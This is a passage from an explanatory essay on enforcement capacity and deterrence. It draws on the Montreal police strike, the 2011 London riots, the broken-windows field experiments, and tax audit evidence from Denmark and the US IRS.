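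Montreal lost nearly all its police at once on 7 October 1969, when the morning shift went to a meeting about pay instead of going on patrol at 8 a.m. According to Time's *City Without Cops*, the first bank robbery had happened by 11:20, and shops were closing by noon. That evening taxi drivers, angry that they couldn't serve the airport, led a crowd of several hundred to storm the garage of the limousine company that had the franchise. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot* reports one police officer dead, about 30 people injured and $2 million in damage over 16 hours. Quebec sent in about 800 provincial police, called for the army and ordered the strikers back to work, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past.

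The Montreal police strike does not prove that only the police hold a city together, though people often cite it as proof. The firefighters were on strike too, and the drivers' quarrel with the limousine company was not new. Frank's essay on violent labour conflicts treats that quarrel as a struggle that ran through 1968 and 1969. The strike gave the drivers an opportunity to act on an existing grievance. It is also not a clear case of swamping, because enforcement had collapsed before the crimes began, as in occupied Denmark, and even a lone bank robber had little to fear that morning.

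### How close is an ordinary city to tipping?

In the parking lot model, violation responds to capacity with an elasticity of −*e*/(1 − *e*). Working backwards, if crime falls by *r* per cent for every one per cent increase in police, then

*e* = *r*/(1 + *r*)

A response of one third implies that *e* is one quarter. The last column of the table was calculated for this reference and does not appear in any of the studies.

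| Study | Crime | Elasticity to police | Implied *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and Schargrodsky | Car theft | −0.17 or −0.33 | 0.15 or 0.25 |
| Draca and colleagues | All crime | −0.32 | 0.24 |
| Chalfin and McCrary | Property | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chalfin and McCrary | Violent | −0.34 | 0.25 |
| Chalfin and McCrary | Murder | −0.67 | 0.40 |
| Mello | All, weighted by cost | −1.17 | 0.54 |
| Chalfin and colleagues | Serious crime | −1.1 | 0.52 |

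These values are well below 1, the point at which increases in crime would become self-sustaining. The swamping loop increases the effect of extra police by a third if *e* is 0.25 and more than doubles it if *e* is 0.54. So swamping may usefully increase the effect of hiring officers, but on these figures a typical city is not balanced between two very different levels of crime.

The calculation is rough. It also assumes that the city is at a stable equilibrium, so it can show how far the city is from tipping but cannot show that it has tipped. The result, *r*/(1 + *r*), is less than 1 however large *r* is, and even the extreme estimate of −4.4 gives only 0.81.

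It also assumes that the loop has had time to finish. McCrary (2018) stresses that studies of this kind measure the short-run effect of police, which may differ from the long-run effect. If offenders in London had time to react only to the extra officers, and not to the higher risk each faced once fewer offenders were competing for police attention, the whole response is the first round and *e* is 0.32 instead of 0.24, which would hardly matter. For Mello's cities, the same reasoning would make *e* 1.17, past the tipping point. This is unlikely, because offenders had several years to react, but it shows how much the estimate depends on timing.

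Police also prevent crime in ways that the model leaves out. An arrest can take a prolific offender off the street, and counting the crimes this prevents as deterrence overstates *e*. A guard outside a synagogue deters car thieves by standing there, so his effect does not weaken as crime grows elsewhere.

The arrest figures suggest that police presence matters a good deal. In the model, a city that is using all its capacity punishes more people when it adds officers. Chalfin and colleagues found instead that each officer hired reduced arrests for serious crimes by 1 to 1.6. Each officer also prevented 18 to 24 serious crimes. There was about one arrest for every 5.7 such crimes, so arrests would have fallen by three or four if the risk of arrest per crime had stayed the same. Arrests fell by less than that, so the risk rose. But if that risk were the only deterrent, total arrests could fall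 only if *e* were above 1, and the table gives 0.52. The simplest explanation is that visible officers deter people even when they arrest nobody.

City averages can also hide local tipping. Suppose a city with ten equally violent neighbourhoods increases its police by 10 per cent. One neighbourhood tips and its crime falls by 80 per cent, while the other nine don't change. Crime across the city falls by 8 per cent, and the formula gives an *e* of 0.44, as though the whole city were stable and moderately responsive. Vital City's *Cities Aren't Putting Police Officers Where They're Needed Most* argues that Chicago has too few officers in its most violent neighbourhoods. It adds that police hear about only 40 per cent of violent crimes other than homicide, partly because some residents don't expect a prompt response. Recorded crime may therefore be least reliable where swamping is most likely.

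### Four nights in London

In all these studies the number of offenders changes slowly, but in a riot it can multiply within an evening. On 4 August 2011 police shot and killed Mark Duggan in Tottenham, north London. Two days later a protest outside the local police station turned into a riot, which spread across London and then to other English cities.

| Night | Officers deployed in London | Main places affected |
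|---|---|---|
| Saturday 6 August | About 3,500 | Tottenham, Wood Green |
| Sunday 7 August | About 4,300 | Enfield, Brixton and other parts of London |
| Monday 8 August | About 6,000 | Much of London, Birmingham, Liverpool |
| Tuesday 9 August | About 16,000 | Manchester, Salford, the West Midlands |

There is no comparable count of rioters for each night. The Riots Communities and Victims Panel, which the government set up afterwards, estimated that 13,000 to 15,000 people took part across England over five days. Police recorded about 5,000 related crimes, roughly two thirds of them in London.

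The riots fit the definition of swamping better than Montreal does. On an ordinary evening, someone who broke into a Tottenham shop in front of the police would have expected to be arrested. When hundreds were doing it, officers had to protect fire crews and hold their lines, and every arrest took some officers away from that work.

London's police increased the number of officers deployed by about 70 per cent between Saturday and Monday, but the disorder still grew. On Tuesday, with help from other forces, they nearly tripled Monday's number, and the city was largely quiet. This fits the parking lot example, in which adding a second and third officer changes nothing but adding a fourth clears the cars. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded that the extra officers had ended the disorder, and that it had spread chiefly because people saw that the police had lost control of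 some streets. But the timing alone doesn't prove that the surge worked, because many London shops closed early on Tuesday and some of those who wanted to riot may already have done so.

### Punishment after the event

The police and courts had far more capacity to punish rioters over the following year than during the riots. Police searched thousands of hours of camera footage, and some courts sat through the night to deal with the first arrests. A year later, courts had sentenced about 2,100 people, according to Ministry of Justice figures. If 14,000 took part, that is about one in seven. About 1,400 were sent straight to prison, with an average sentence of 17 months, compared with less than four months for similar offences in 2010.

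In *Crime Deterrence: Evidence from the London 2011 Riots* (2014), Brian Bell, Laura Jaitman and Stephen Machin found that the kinds of crime rioters had committed fell across London in the six months after the riots, even in neighbourhoods that had seen no rioting. Other kinds of crime rose, which suggests that some offenders switched to them. The economists attribute the fall to the tougher sentences.

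That challenges the view that severity adds little to deterrence. But these sentences also came quickly and received enormous publicity, so people may have concluded that punishment had become more certain as well as harsher. The study can't show what rioters feared on the night, when nobody knew how severe the courts would be. It does suggest that a few days of mass violation need not leave a city stuck in a high-crime equilibrium if the authorities respond forcefully.

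### Weak police or angry crowds?

Researchers who have modelled the riots find signs that participation spread. Peter Baudains, Alex Braithwaite and Shane Johnson (2013), in *Target Choice During Extreme Events*, found that rioters tended to choose places close to home and places where there had been rioting in the previous 24 hours. Toby Davies and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Model of the London Riots and Their Policing* (2013), reproduced the broad pattern by combining contagion, travel distance and the deterrent effect of police. Neither result shows why people joined in. A riot nearby could signal that the police were overstretched, but it could also provide an example to follow or a crowd to identify with. (Threshold models, which describe how each person's decision depends on the number already taking part, come with the case of East Germany.)

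*Reading the Riots* (2011), a study by the Guardian and the London School of Economics, interviewed 270 people who took part in the riots. About 85 per cent called policing an important or very important cause, and 73 per cent said that police had stopped and searched them in the previous year. Many described anger at how officers treated them, while others spoke of a chance to take things without getting caught. Looters have reason to claim a respectable motive, but they are unlikely to have invented their resentment of the police, since the riots began with a police shooting.

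*A Social Identity Model of Riot Diffusion* (John Drury, Clifford Stott and colleagues, 2020) reports two influences on how the riots spread, based on interviews with 68 participants. Some people identified with rioters elsewhere because they shared a hostility to the police. Others saw that the police were vulnerable and took the opportunity. These influences can reinforce each other, because people who think of themselves as one crowd are more likely to expect support if they act.

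Grievance doesn't easily explain why the rioting tripled between Saturday and Monday and then stopped in London on Tuesday, because resentment of stop and search had built up over years and did not change that quickly. Perceptions of police weakness did change over those days. But perceived weakness alone can't explain why a riot started in Tottenham, or why most Londoners who watched the same pictures on television stayed at home. The most plausible account is that grievance and identity largely determined who was ready to riot, while the shortage of police helped determine how many of them did.

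## Whether visible violations spread, tested with graffiti and litter in Groningen

Looters in the English riots may have been following other people's example as well as exploiting a shortage of police. Researchers have studied the effect of example with much smaller violations, such as littering and graffiti. Psychologists call what people commonly do in a place a descriptive norm, and what people approve of an injunctive norm. The two conflict on a littered pavement, since most people disapprove of littering but many have evidently done it there.

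The best-known account of how visible violations spread is the broken windows theory, named after James Q. Wilson and George Kelling's 1982 magazine article *Broken Windows*. They argued that if a building has one broken window and nobody repairs it, people will soon break the rest. The unrepaired window is "a signal that no one cares", so people can break another without consequence. New York, Chicago and Los Angeles later adopted at least parts of the theory, mainly by enforcing laws against minor offences more aggressively.

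"No one cares" could mean that nobody minds any more, or that nobody will do anything about it. Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, takes the second reading, in which disorder directly weakens deterrence by making potential offenders think punishment is less likely. Wilson and Kelling also described a slower process, in which frightened residents avoid the streets and stop intervening, which lowers offenders' actual risk too.

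### Six experiments in Groningen

In *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) tested the immediate effect of visible violations in the Dutch city of Groningen. They arranged a public place so that people either could or could not tell that others had broken one rule, and a hidden observer counted how many then broke a different rule.

| Sign of disorder | Violation counted | People observed (order, disorder) | Rate with order | Rate with disorder |
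|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in an alley | Littering | 77, 77 | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence | Trespassing | 44, 49 | 27% | 82% |
| Abandoned shopping trolleys | Littering | 60, 60 | 30% | 58% |
| Sound of illegal fireworks | Littering | 50, 46 | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a mailbox | Theft | 71, 60 | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a mailbox | Theft | 71, 72 | 13% | 25% |

In the alley, cyclists returned to find a flyer from a non-existent sportswear shop attached to their handlebars. There was no bin, so they had to take the flyer with them, drop it or hang it on another bicycle. Dropping it or hanging it on another bicycle counted as littering. A sign prohibited graffiti. Littering more than doubled when the wall behind the sign was covered in graffiti.

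The second experiment used a fence across the entrance to a car park, with a gap about half a metre wide. One police notice banned locking bicycles to the fence, and another directed people to an entrance 200 metres away. When four bicycles were locked to the fence, the share of people who squeezed through the gap tripled.

Drivers in a parking garage found flyers on their windscreens. Four shopping trolleys had been left there despite a notice asking shoppers to return them, and the researchers had smeared the handles with petroleum jelly so that nobody would take them away. In the fireworks experiment, people in a bicycle shed heard fireworks but did not see them. This experiment took place two weeks before New Year, when setting off fireworks carried a €60 fine.

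For the last two experiments, the researchers left an envelope sticking out of a mailbox with a €5 note visible through its window. Nine of 71 passers-by stole it when the mailbox and the ground were clean. Sixteen of 60 stole it when the mailbox had graffiti on it, and 18 of 72 did when there was litter on the ground.

Graffiti led to littering and litter led to theft, so people were not simply copying what they saw. Keizer and colleagues suppose that people want to behave properly but also want comfort and money. When people see evidence that others have ignored one rule, their wish to behave properly weakens and the other motives have more influence on what they do. Keizer and colleagues call this the cross-norm inhibition effect.

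They also argue that the passers-by were not responding to a lower risk of punishment. Police in Groningen generally tolerate littering but not theft, so litter gives a thief no reason to expect to go unpunished. This argument is strongest for the parking garage, where a shop had asked for its trolleys back without threatening any penalty and the police would probably have ignored the littering too. It is weakest for the fence, which produced the largest effect. Both notices there came from the police, so bicycles locked beside one notice were fair evidence that nobody was enforcing the other. At the mailbox, a thief may have worried less about the police than about whether anybody was watching that corner.

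### How reliable are the results?

Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker raised many objections in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014). The experiments had no protocol for scoring behaviour and no check that two observers would have recorded the same thing. Other differences between the conditions could have affected the results. The tests also treated each passer-by as independent, which is wrong if, for example, people see what the person before them did. Checking the data repeatedly as they come in, or running many tests, also makes a false positive more likely.

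The theft results are the most fragile. The two disorderly mailboxes share a comparison group of 71 people, so if those people happened to be unusually honest, both effects are exaggerated. The paper gives the litter result a P value of 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but the reported chi-squared statistic of 3.545 corresponds to a two-sided P value of about 0.06. The first four differences are much too large for such a slip to matter, though observer bias could still have inflated them.

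### Munich, Seattle and Oxford

In *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation* (2014), Keuschnigg and Wolbring repeated two of the Groningen experiments in Munich. At two student dormitories, 35 per cent of cyclists littered when the bicycle park was clean and 54 per cent when it was full of rubbish. The dirty condition came a week after the clean one, so some students may have littered because they were annoyed to find the same flyer again.

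In their theft experiment, "lost" letters lay in front of mailboxes, with two wrecked bicycles nearby as the disorder. Theft rose from 13 to 20 per cent overall, but the effect depended on how much money was showing. It rose from 10 to 21 per cent with a €5 note, rose by a smaller and statistically insignificant amount with €10, and did not change with €100. Keuschnigg and Wolbring infer that people use their surroundings to guess the risk of a sanction when little is at stake, but think harder about the actual consequences when the stakes are high. The result fits a theory of norms equally well, since many people who would pocket €5 in a scruffy street might think taking €100 is plainly wrong in any street.

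They also watched pedestrians at red lights. Of those who saw somebody else cross, 45 per cent crossed too, compared with 18 per cent of the others. The first group had only 29 people, and the people they saw were ordinary pedestrians, not actors. All the crossings were near public transport stops, so some pairs may have crossed because both were hurrying to catch the same train.

The larger studies support the theory less. Volker (2017), in *Revisiting Broken Windows*, ran 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods and found smaller effects than the Groningen team had. In Seattle, investigators left a letter containing a visible $5 bill near a mailbox, sometimes adding litter and a graffiti-covered sign. Lanfear found that the litter and graffiti had no effect on theft. The final results, from 3,481 passers-by, appear in Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach's *Disorder and Social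 Control*.

| | Clean | Disorderly |
|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | 1,700 | 1,781 |
| Stole the letter | 28 (1.6%) | 28 (1.6%) |
| Posted the letter | 176 (10.4%) | 136 (7.6%) |
| Walked past | 1,496 (88.0%) | 1,617 (90.8%) |

Thefts were so rare that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the passers-by acted independently, the counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about 40 per cent to a rise of about 60 per cent, but are hard to reconcile with a doubling, as in Groningen. A repeat in Oxford in 2022, with 3,808 people, gave similar results. Disorder did make people less likely to post the letter, so it seems to have made them less helpful without increasing theft.

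A second Seattle experiment measured how often passers-by actually object to littering. A member of the team dropped litter in front of them, near a bin with a no-littering sign. Somebody objected in 13 of about 288 trials on clean streets and in the same number on disorderly ones. Anyone who took the disorder to mean that nobody would complain would therefore have been wrong, although complaints were too rare to rule out a moderate difference between the two settings.

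### From litter to serious crime

Stealing a €5 note is much less serious than robbery, so the Groningen result may not extend to serious crime. Many neighbourhoods have both disorder and serious crime, but the two may share a cause. Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush filmed streets in Chicago and compared the disorder they saw with local crime. After they adjusted for how willing residents were to keep order themselves, disorder no longer predicted crime, except for robbery. Lanfear notes that if disorder makes residents less willing to intervene, this adjustment removes part of the effect that the theory predicts.

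The evidence from New York is no clearer. Crime fell after the city's police began to pursue minor offences in the 1990s, and many people credited the new policy. In *Broken Windows* (2006), Bernard Harcourt and Jens Ludwig showed that the police had made the most arrests for minor offences in the precincts where crime had risen furthest during the crack epidemic. Crime there would probably have fallen back anyway. Harcourt and Ludwig also used an experiment in five cities that gave randomly chosen families in public housing the chance to move. Those who moved to areas with less disorder were no less likely to offend, though their new neighbourhoods differed in other ways too.

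Daniel O'Brien, Chelsea Farrell and Brandon Welsh reviewed 96 studies of how neighbourhood disorder affects residents, and found no consistent evidence that it makes them more aggressive. Northeastern University (2019), where they did the research, announced that they had "debunked" broken windows theory. In their own summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *How Broken Windows Do—and Do Not—Matter*, the researchers made the more specific claim that support for the theory came disproportionately from studies with weak designs. Some didn't account for residents' income, and others relied on residents' own descriptions of local disorder, which may reflect a gloomy outlook as much as the state of the street. The review concerns the lasting effect of living among disorder, so it doesn't rule out a brief effect on someone who walks past graffiti.

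The most direct evidence on whether minor crimes lead to major ones comes from Dallas. In *Do "Broken Windows" Matter?*, Caetano and Maheshri (2013) used almost two million police reports from 2000 to 2007 to track six types of crime week by week in 32 neighbourhoods. To separate offenders' responses from those of the police, who may move officers after a burst of crime, they assumed that offenders react quickly to nearby crimes, while police decisions cover larger areas.

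Preventing one minor crime, such as vandalism, led to about 0.1 fewer minor crimes later but had no significant effect on more serious ones. Preventing one robbery led to about 0.1 fewer robberies and 0.18 fewer minor crimes later, and preventing one burglary led to about 0.4 fewer burglaries. On these figures, police who want to reduce violent crime would do better to target it directly.

They also show that this kind of spread is far from self-sustaining. If each burglary directly leads to *m* more, it leads to *m*/(1 − *m*) in total, as in the swamping loop. A total of 0.4 makes *m* about 0.29, well below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining wave. The calculation ignores effects between different types of crime, and weekly data would miss a neighbourhood's decay over many years.

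### Cleaning up vacant lots

Randomised trials of clean-ups give the theory its best support. Charles Branas and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 541 vacant lots in Philadelphia to landscaping, a simpler clean-up or no treatment. In neighbourhoods below the poverty line, gun violence around the treated lots fell by 29 per cent, burglary by 22 per cent and crime overall by 13 per cent. Anthony Braga and Brenda Bond ran a trial in Lowell, Massachusetts, in which police reduced disorder in randomly chosen trouble spots. Calls for help fell, and the researchers found that physical improvements contributed more to the drop than arrests for minor offences did.

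It is much less certain that the clean-ups worked by removing a bad example. Clearing an overgrown lot also removes a good place to hide a gun. People living near the treated lots in Philadelphia reported spending far more time socialising outdoors, so an offender would have faced more potential witnesses. His real risk of being caught may have risen, and his perceived risk with it.

### Cheating that nobody can detect

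To show that norms matter separately from risk, an experiment has to change what people know about others' behaviour without changing their perceived chance of punishment. None of the street experiments did this convincingly. Keizer and colleagues inferred from local police practice what people thought about their risk, Keuschnigg and Wolbring assumed the opposite, and neither team reports asking passers-by. A better street experiment would put the graffiti where an attendant was visibly fining everyone who littered. If littering still rose, a lower perceived risk would be an unlikely reason.

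Andreas Diekmann, Wojtek Przepiorka and Heiko Rauhut removed the risk of punishment in a laboratory experiment. They had 466 people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported, so nobody could find out who had lied. Keuschnigg and Wolbring cite the finding that people became more likely to cheat after learning that others had. Because there was never any punishment to fear, the example of others must have made the difference. The stakes were small, so the experiment doesn't establish how strong the effect would be for a crime with a victim.

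Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016) used a similar task with 2,568 young people in 23 countries. They ranked the countries by the extent of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in 2003, when the participants were too young to have contributed much. People from countries with more rule-breaking claimed higher rolls on average, even though lying was equally safe everywhere. Growing up among violations may therefore weaken honesty itself as well as the fear of being caught. But countries where rule-breaking is common also differ from others in wealth and government, and Gächter and Schulz could not randomly assign people to grow up in particular countries.

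## Tax audits in Denmark and the United States

People can gain by putting false figures on a tax return, and tax authorities seldom check them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited 0.3 per cent of individual returns for 2021, according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026). Yet Americans pay about 85 per cent of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time, writes the former IRS research official Barry Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. If fear of an audit explains this, people are responding strongly to a very small risk. Otherwise, it is hard to see what the IRS loses by auditing fewer people, as it has for much of the time since 2010.

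### A taxpayer who calculates

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to taxes in 1972. As Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* recalls, they treated evasion as a gamble by somebody who dislikes risk. The taxpayer earns *W*, declares *X* and pays tax at rate *t* on what he declares. With probability *p* the authority audits him, finds the rest and takes a share *π* of it, which is higher than *t*. He chooses *X* to maximise his expected utility, which is his satisfaction in each outcome weighted by its probability:

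(1 − *p*) × *U*(*W* − *tX*) + *p* × *U*(*W* − *tX* − *π*(*W* − *X*))

The first dollar a taxpayer hides saves him the tax *t* for certain and costs him the penalty *π* with probability *p*, so he hides something whenever *pπ* is less than *t*.

Suppose a self-employed man earns $100,000 and owes 30 per cent of it in tax. If an auditor catches him evading, he pays the missing tax plus a fine of 75 per cent of that tax, the American penalty for civil fraud. That makes *π* 0.525, and he will report all his income only if the chance of an audit is at least 57 per cent. The table assumes that losing one per cent of his income would bother him equally at any income.

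| Chance of an audit | Tax he hides, out of $30,000 |
|---|---|
| 57% or more | $0 |
| 50% | About $11,700 |
| 40% | $28,000 |
| 39% or less | Practically all of it |

At the real audit rate, the model's taxpayer hides all his income. He would do the same if the IRS doubled or halved its audits, just as Kleiman's commuters ignored the second and third officers. Most taxpayers don't behave like this. Either they have reasons to pay that the model leaves out, or the audit rate is a poor measure of their chance of getting caught.

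### When everybody claims to be poor

Allingham and Sandmo took the chance of an audit as given. In Bassetto and Phelan's *Tax Riots* (2008), that chance depends on what other taxpayers do, which is why the tax riot mentioned in connection with Lima can arise. The government can't see what households earn, so it audits households at random and punishes those it finds under-reporting.

In a small example, 900 of 1,000 taxpayers have high incomes and owe tax, while 100 have low incomes and owe nothing. The authority can carry out 60 audits and sensibly uses them all on people who report low incomes. If one high earner lies, he joins the 100 honest low earners and faces a 59 per cent chance of an audit. With a 75 per cent fine, that is just enough to make lying a bad bet, even for somebody who doesn't mind risk. But a fifth liar would break even on average, and a sixth would come out ahead.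 If all 900 lie, each has only a 6 per cent chance of an audit.

The authority would need 572 audits to rule out this outcome, nearly ten times as many as it needs when people are honest. A government that wants the cheapest scheme under which honesty pays when everyone else is honest will choose about 60 audits. Bassetto and Phelan prove that the best scheme found by the standard methods has a riot as a second equilibrium, and examine three other ways to design a tax with this danger in mind. An early version by Phelan and Bassetto (2004) makes the limit on the number of audits explicit.

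The proof shows that a riot is possible, but not how likely one is. It also depends on the government being unable to see what people earn, which is true for a street trader but hardly for a schoolteacher.

### The Danish experiment

Henrik Kleven and four colleagues worked with Denmark's tax authority to find out how much this assumption matters. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) describes their experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people from both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that half of their group would be.

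The auditors found that people had evaded tax on 37 per cent of self-reported income, but on only 0.3 per cent of income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authority. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* gives rates of 0.2 to 0.9 per cent for the different kinds of third-party income. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, so the overall evasion rate works out at about 2 per cent.

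To hide part of her salary, a Dane has to delete a figure that the tax authority already has. The authority will almost certainly catch her, no matter how few returns it audits. Someone who hides a cash payment for painting a fence is much less likely to be caught. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes pay their taxes mainly because they are unable to cheat, and less because they are unwilling to.

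The second-year results showed that people respond to the risk of an audit when they have something to hide. People the tax authority had audited voluntarily reported more income the next year. Letters warning of an audit had a similar effect, which was stronger when the audit was certain than when there was a 50 percent chance of one. Income reported by third parties hardly changed, because there was little evasion to deter.

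The auditors could measure only the evasion they found, and they could also have missed wages that an employer paid in cash and never recorded. People who want to cheat may choose work that lets them. If so, making a plumber's customers report what they pay him would reduce his evasion by less than the gap between 37 and 0.3 per cent suggests. The letters gave taxpayers a 50 or 100 per cent chance of being audited, so the response to them may not show how people respond to ordinary enforcement. No tax authority could keep the risk that high for everyone, and taxpayers might not notice a change from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent.

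### Letting computers check every return

The United States relies on third parties in much the same way. Employers withhold income tax from wages and send it to the government. The IRS estimates that in the financial year to September 2025, withholding brought in $1.95 trillion, about two thirds of individual income tax before refunds. The IRS also received about 4.2 billion electronic reports of wages, interest and other payments.

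The IRS's *Compliance presence* explains that computers compare these reports with people's tax returns, and the agency then contacts those whose figures don't match. It closed 987,460 such cases in the 2025 financial year, about twice the number of audits. In another 592,773 cases it used the reports to deal with people who had filed no return, sometimes by preparing one for them. As a result, according to Johnson, Americans report wages with 99 per cent accuracy, but misreport about 55 per cent of income on which the IRS gets little or no information.

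Auditors' time limits how many returns they can examine, but a computer can check a million more against employers' wage reports at almost no extra cost. If twice as many people leave out some of their wages, each is still as likely to be flagged. Withholding also reduces the number of people in a position to cheat, because the employer sends in the tax for everyone on its payroll. A firm with hundreds of workers could agree with them to report lower wages, but any one of them could expose the arrangement, and the firm would lose its tax deduction for the unreported wages.

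The later steps are still limited by staff, who must answer taxpayers who dispute a notice and collect what people admit they owe but don't pay. During the pandemic the IRS paused some of its automated notices and collection programmes. *Federal Employee and Retiree Trends Show Increased Tax Noncompliance* reports that the amount owed by current and retired federal employees rose by 32 per cent between 2021 and 2024, partly for this reason. Prices rose by around 15 per cent over the same period, and unpaid debts accumulate when the IRS doesn't pursue them, so the increase is weak evidence that people lost their fear of the IRS.

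### Is it honesty instead?

Tax morale, economists' term for the willingness to pay tax without a threat, is the main rival explanation for high compliance. It does not easily explain the Danish results, because the same country, with the same schools and trust in government, had almost no evasion on one kind of income and a great deal on another. Kleven and colleagues also found that a person's kind of income predicted evasion far better than social characteristics such as age, sex and church membership.

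The model of a calculating taxpayer also doesn't fully fit these results. Danes declared about 63 per cent of the income that no third party reported, and Americans declare about 45 per cent of the income that the IRS has little information about, but the model predicts that they would declare almost none of it. Morale is one possible reason. Another is that people exaggerate very small risks, as in the experiments Kleiman cites. Tax authorities also audit many returns because they look suspicious, so a careless cheat is more likely to be audited than the average taxpayer.

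A church tax in Bavaria comes closer to isolating morale, because the local Protestant church had never enforced it. Nadja Dwenger, Kleven and two colleagues studied the tax in 2016 and found that roughly a fifth of people paid in full anyway. The sums were small and the payers were church members, so this probably overstates how many people would pay in full to a government that never checked. It suggests that morale alone can't produce anything close to 85 per cent.

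Tax morale could still help prevent a tax riot, as the conscientious commuters did in the parking lot, unless people are honest only because they think others are. In 1995 Minnesota sent some taxpayers a letter saying that most people file honest returns, and found no clear effect on what they reported. This is weak evidence against the idea that tax compliance spreads by example, though a letter about strangers may influence people less than a friend who boasts about cheating.

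### Fewer auditors, then more, then fewer

The recent history of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is the closest thing to a national test of what happens when a tax authority loses audit capacity. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the IRS had examined 0.9 per cent of individual returns for 2010 and 0.25 per cent of those for 2019. The agency's workforce, measured in full-time posts, fell from 94,711 in 2010 to 73,519 in 2018.

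| Tax year | All individuals | Claimed the earned income credit | Income $100,000–$200,000 | $1–5 million | $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 2018 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| 2019 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| 2020 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| 2021 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 6.6% |

People who claim the earned income credit, a payment to low-paid workers, are more likely to be audited than people earning $150,000, and they accounted for 45 per cent of the completed audits of 2021 returns. Most audits are done by post and need little work, whereas auditing a rich person can occupy an experienced agent for years. The audit rate for companies with at least $20 billion in assets fell from 64 per cent of 2017 returns to 36 per cent of 2021 returns.

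In 2022 Congress approved nearly $80 billion for the IRS over ten years, but it later took back most of the money meant for enforcement. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* cites staffing figures from the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). The number of staff who audit returns and collect debts rose from 20,098 in September 2023 to 27,217 a year later. After the Trump administration began to shrink the government, the number fell to 19,612 by September 2025 and 17,517 by January 2026. The remaining enforcement money from 2022 ran out in December 2025.

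The staffing cuts immediately reduced audits. The IRS division that deals with small businesses and the self-employed opened no new audits from March to September 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). The IRS started 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals overall than in the previous year. It forecasts that new audits of high-income people will fall from 6,786 in the 2025 financial year to 2,264 in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026).

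The revenue figures are more mixed. Audits brought in about $10 billion in 2024 and $6.5 billion in 2025, but total enforcement revenue fell by only 5 per cent, because most of it comes from collecting unpaid balances. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue then rose by 12 per cent in the first five months of the 2026 financial year (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). Five large cases brought in about $2 billion, and money from an audit often arrives years after the audit began, so revenue is a poor measure of how many people the IRS is checking now. In November 2026 TIGTA called the agency's total headcount "consistent with historical staffing", but *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) adds that many experienced employees had left.

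### Compliance figures that arrive too late

Nobody yet knows whether taxpayers have responded. The IRS measures compliance through the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. Its latest figure is an IRS projection from October 2024, which puts the gap for 2022 at $696 billion. According to Johnson, $539 billion of this came from people and companies that understated what they owed, $94 billion from tax that they declared but didn't pay on time and $63 billion from those who filed no return on time. The IRS was due to publish an update in autumn 2025, and had still not done so by 17 November 2026, as EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) reports. (The $606 billion is what remains after late payments and enforcement.)

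The estimated compliance rate looks very stable. It was about 85 per cent for both 2014 to 2016 and 2022, which the Cato Institute notes is slightly higher than two decades earlier. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* attributes most of the $200 billion growth in the tax gap since 2014–2016 to inflation and a larger economy.

This stability is limited evidence that compliance held up through 2022, because the projection for that year rests partly on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, which the IRS adjusted for changes in what people filed. If self-employed people became more dishonest after 2016 because they noticed that audits had become rare, this method would largely miss it. The estimates do show that compliance did not collapse from 2010 to 2016, the first years of falling audit rates.

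Record tax receipts don't rule out a fall in compliance either. The IRS collected $5.6 trillion in the 2026 financial year, nearly 5 per cent more than in 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). But on the 2022 figures, a one-point fall in the compliance rate would cost about $46 billion, less than a quarter of the year's growth in receipts. Estimates of deliberate fraud are even less precise. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the annual loss between $116 billion and $304 billion, a range so wide that a four-point change in the compliance rate could go undetected.

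### What an audit is worth

Another way to judge the cuts is by how much revenue audits bring in. William Boning, Nathaniel Hendren, Ben Sprung-Keyser and Ellen Stuart measured this in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2024), using the IRS's internal records of audit costs and revenue. They found that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes eventually yields more than $12, compared with about $5 for people in the bottom half.

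Most of that money comes after the audit. The economists followed people whom the IRS had picked at random for audits and found that they paid more tax for years afterward. These extra payments totaled at least three times what the audits themselves had raised. This agrees with the Danish finding that people report more after an audit, and it suggests that the planned cut in high-income audits would be expensive.

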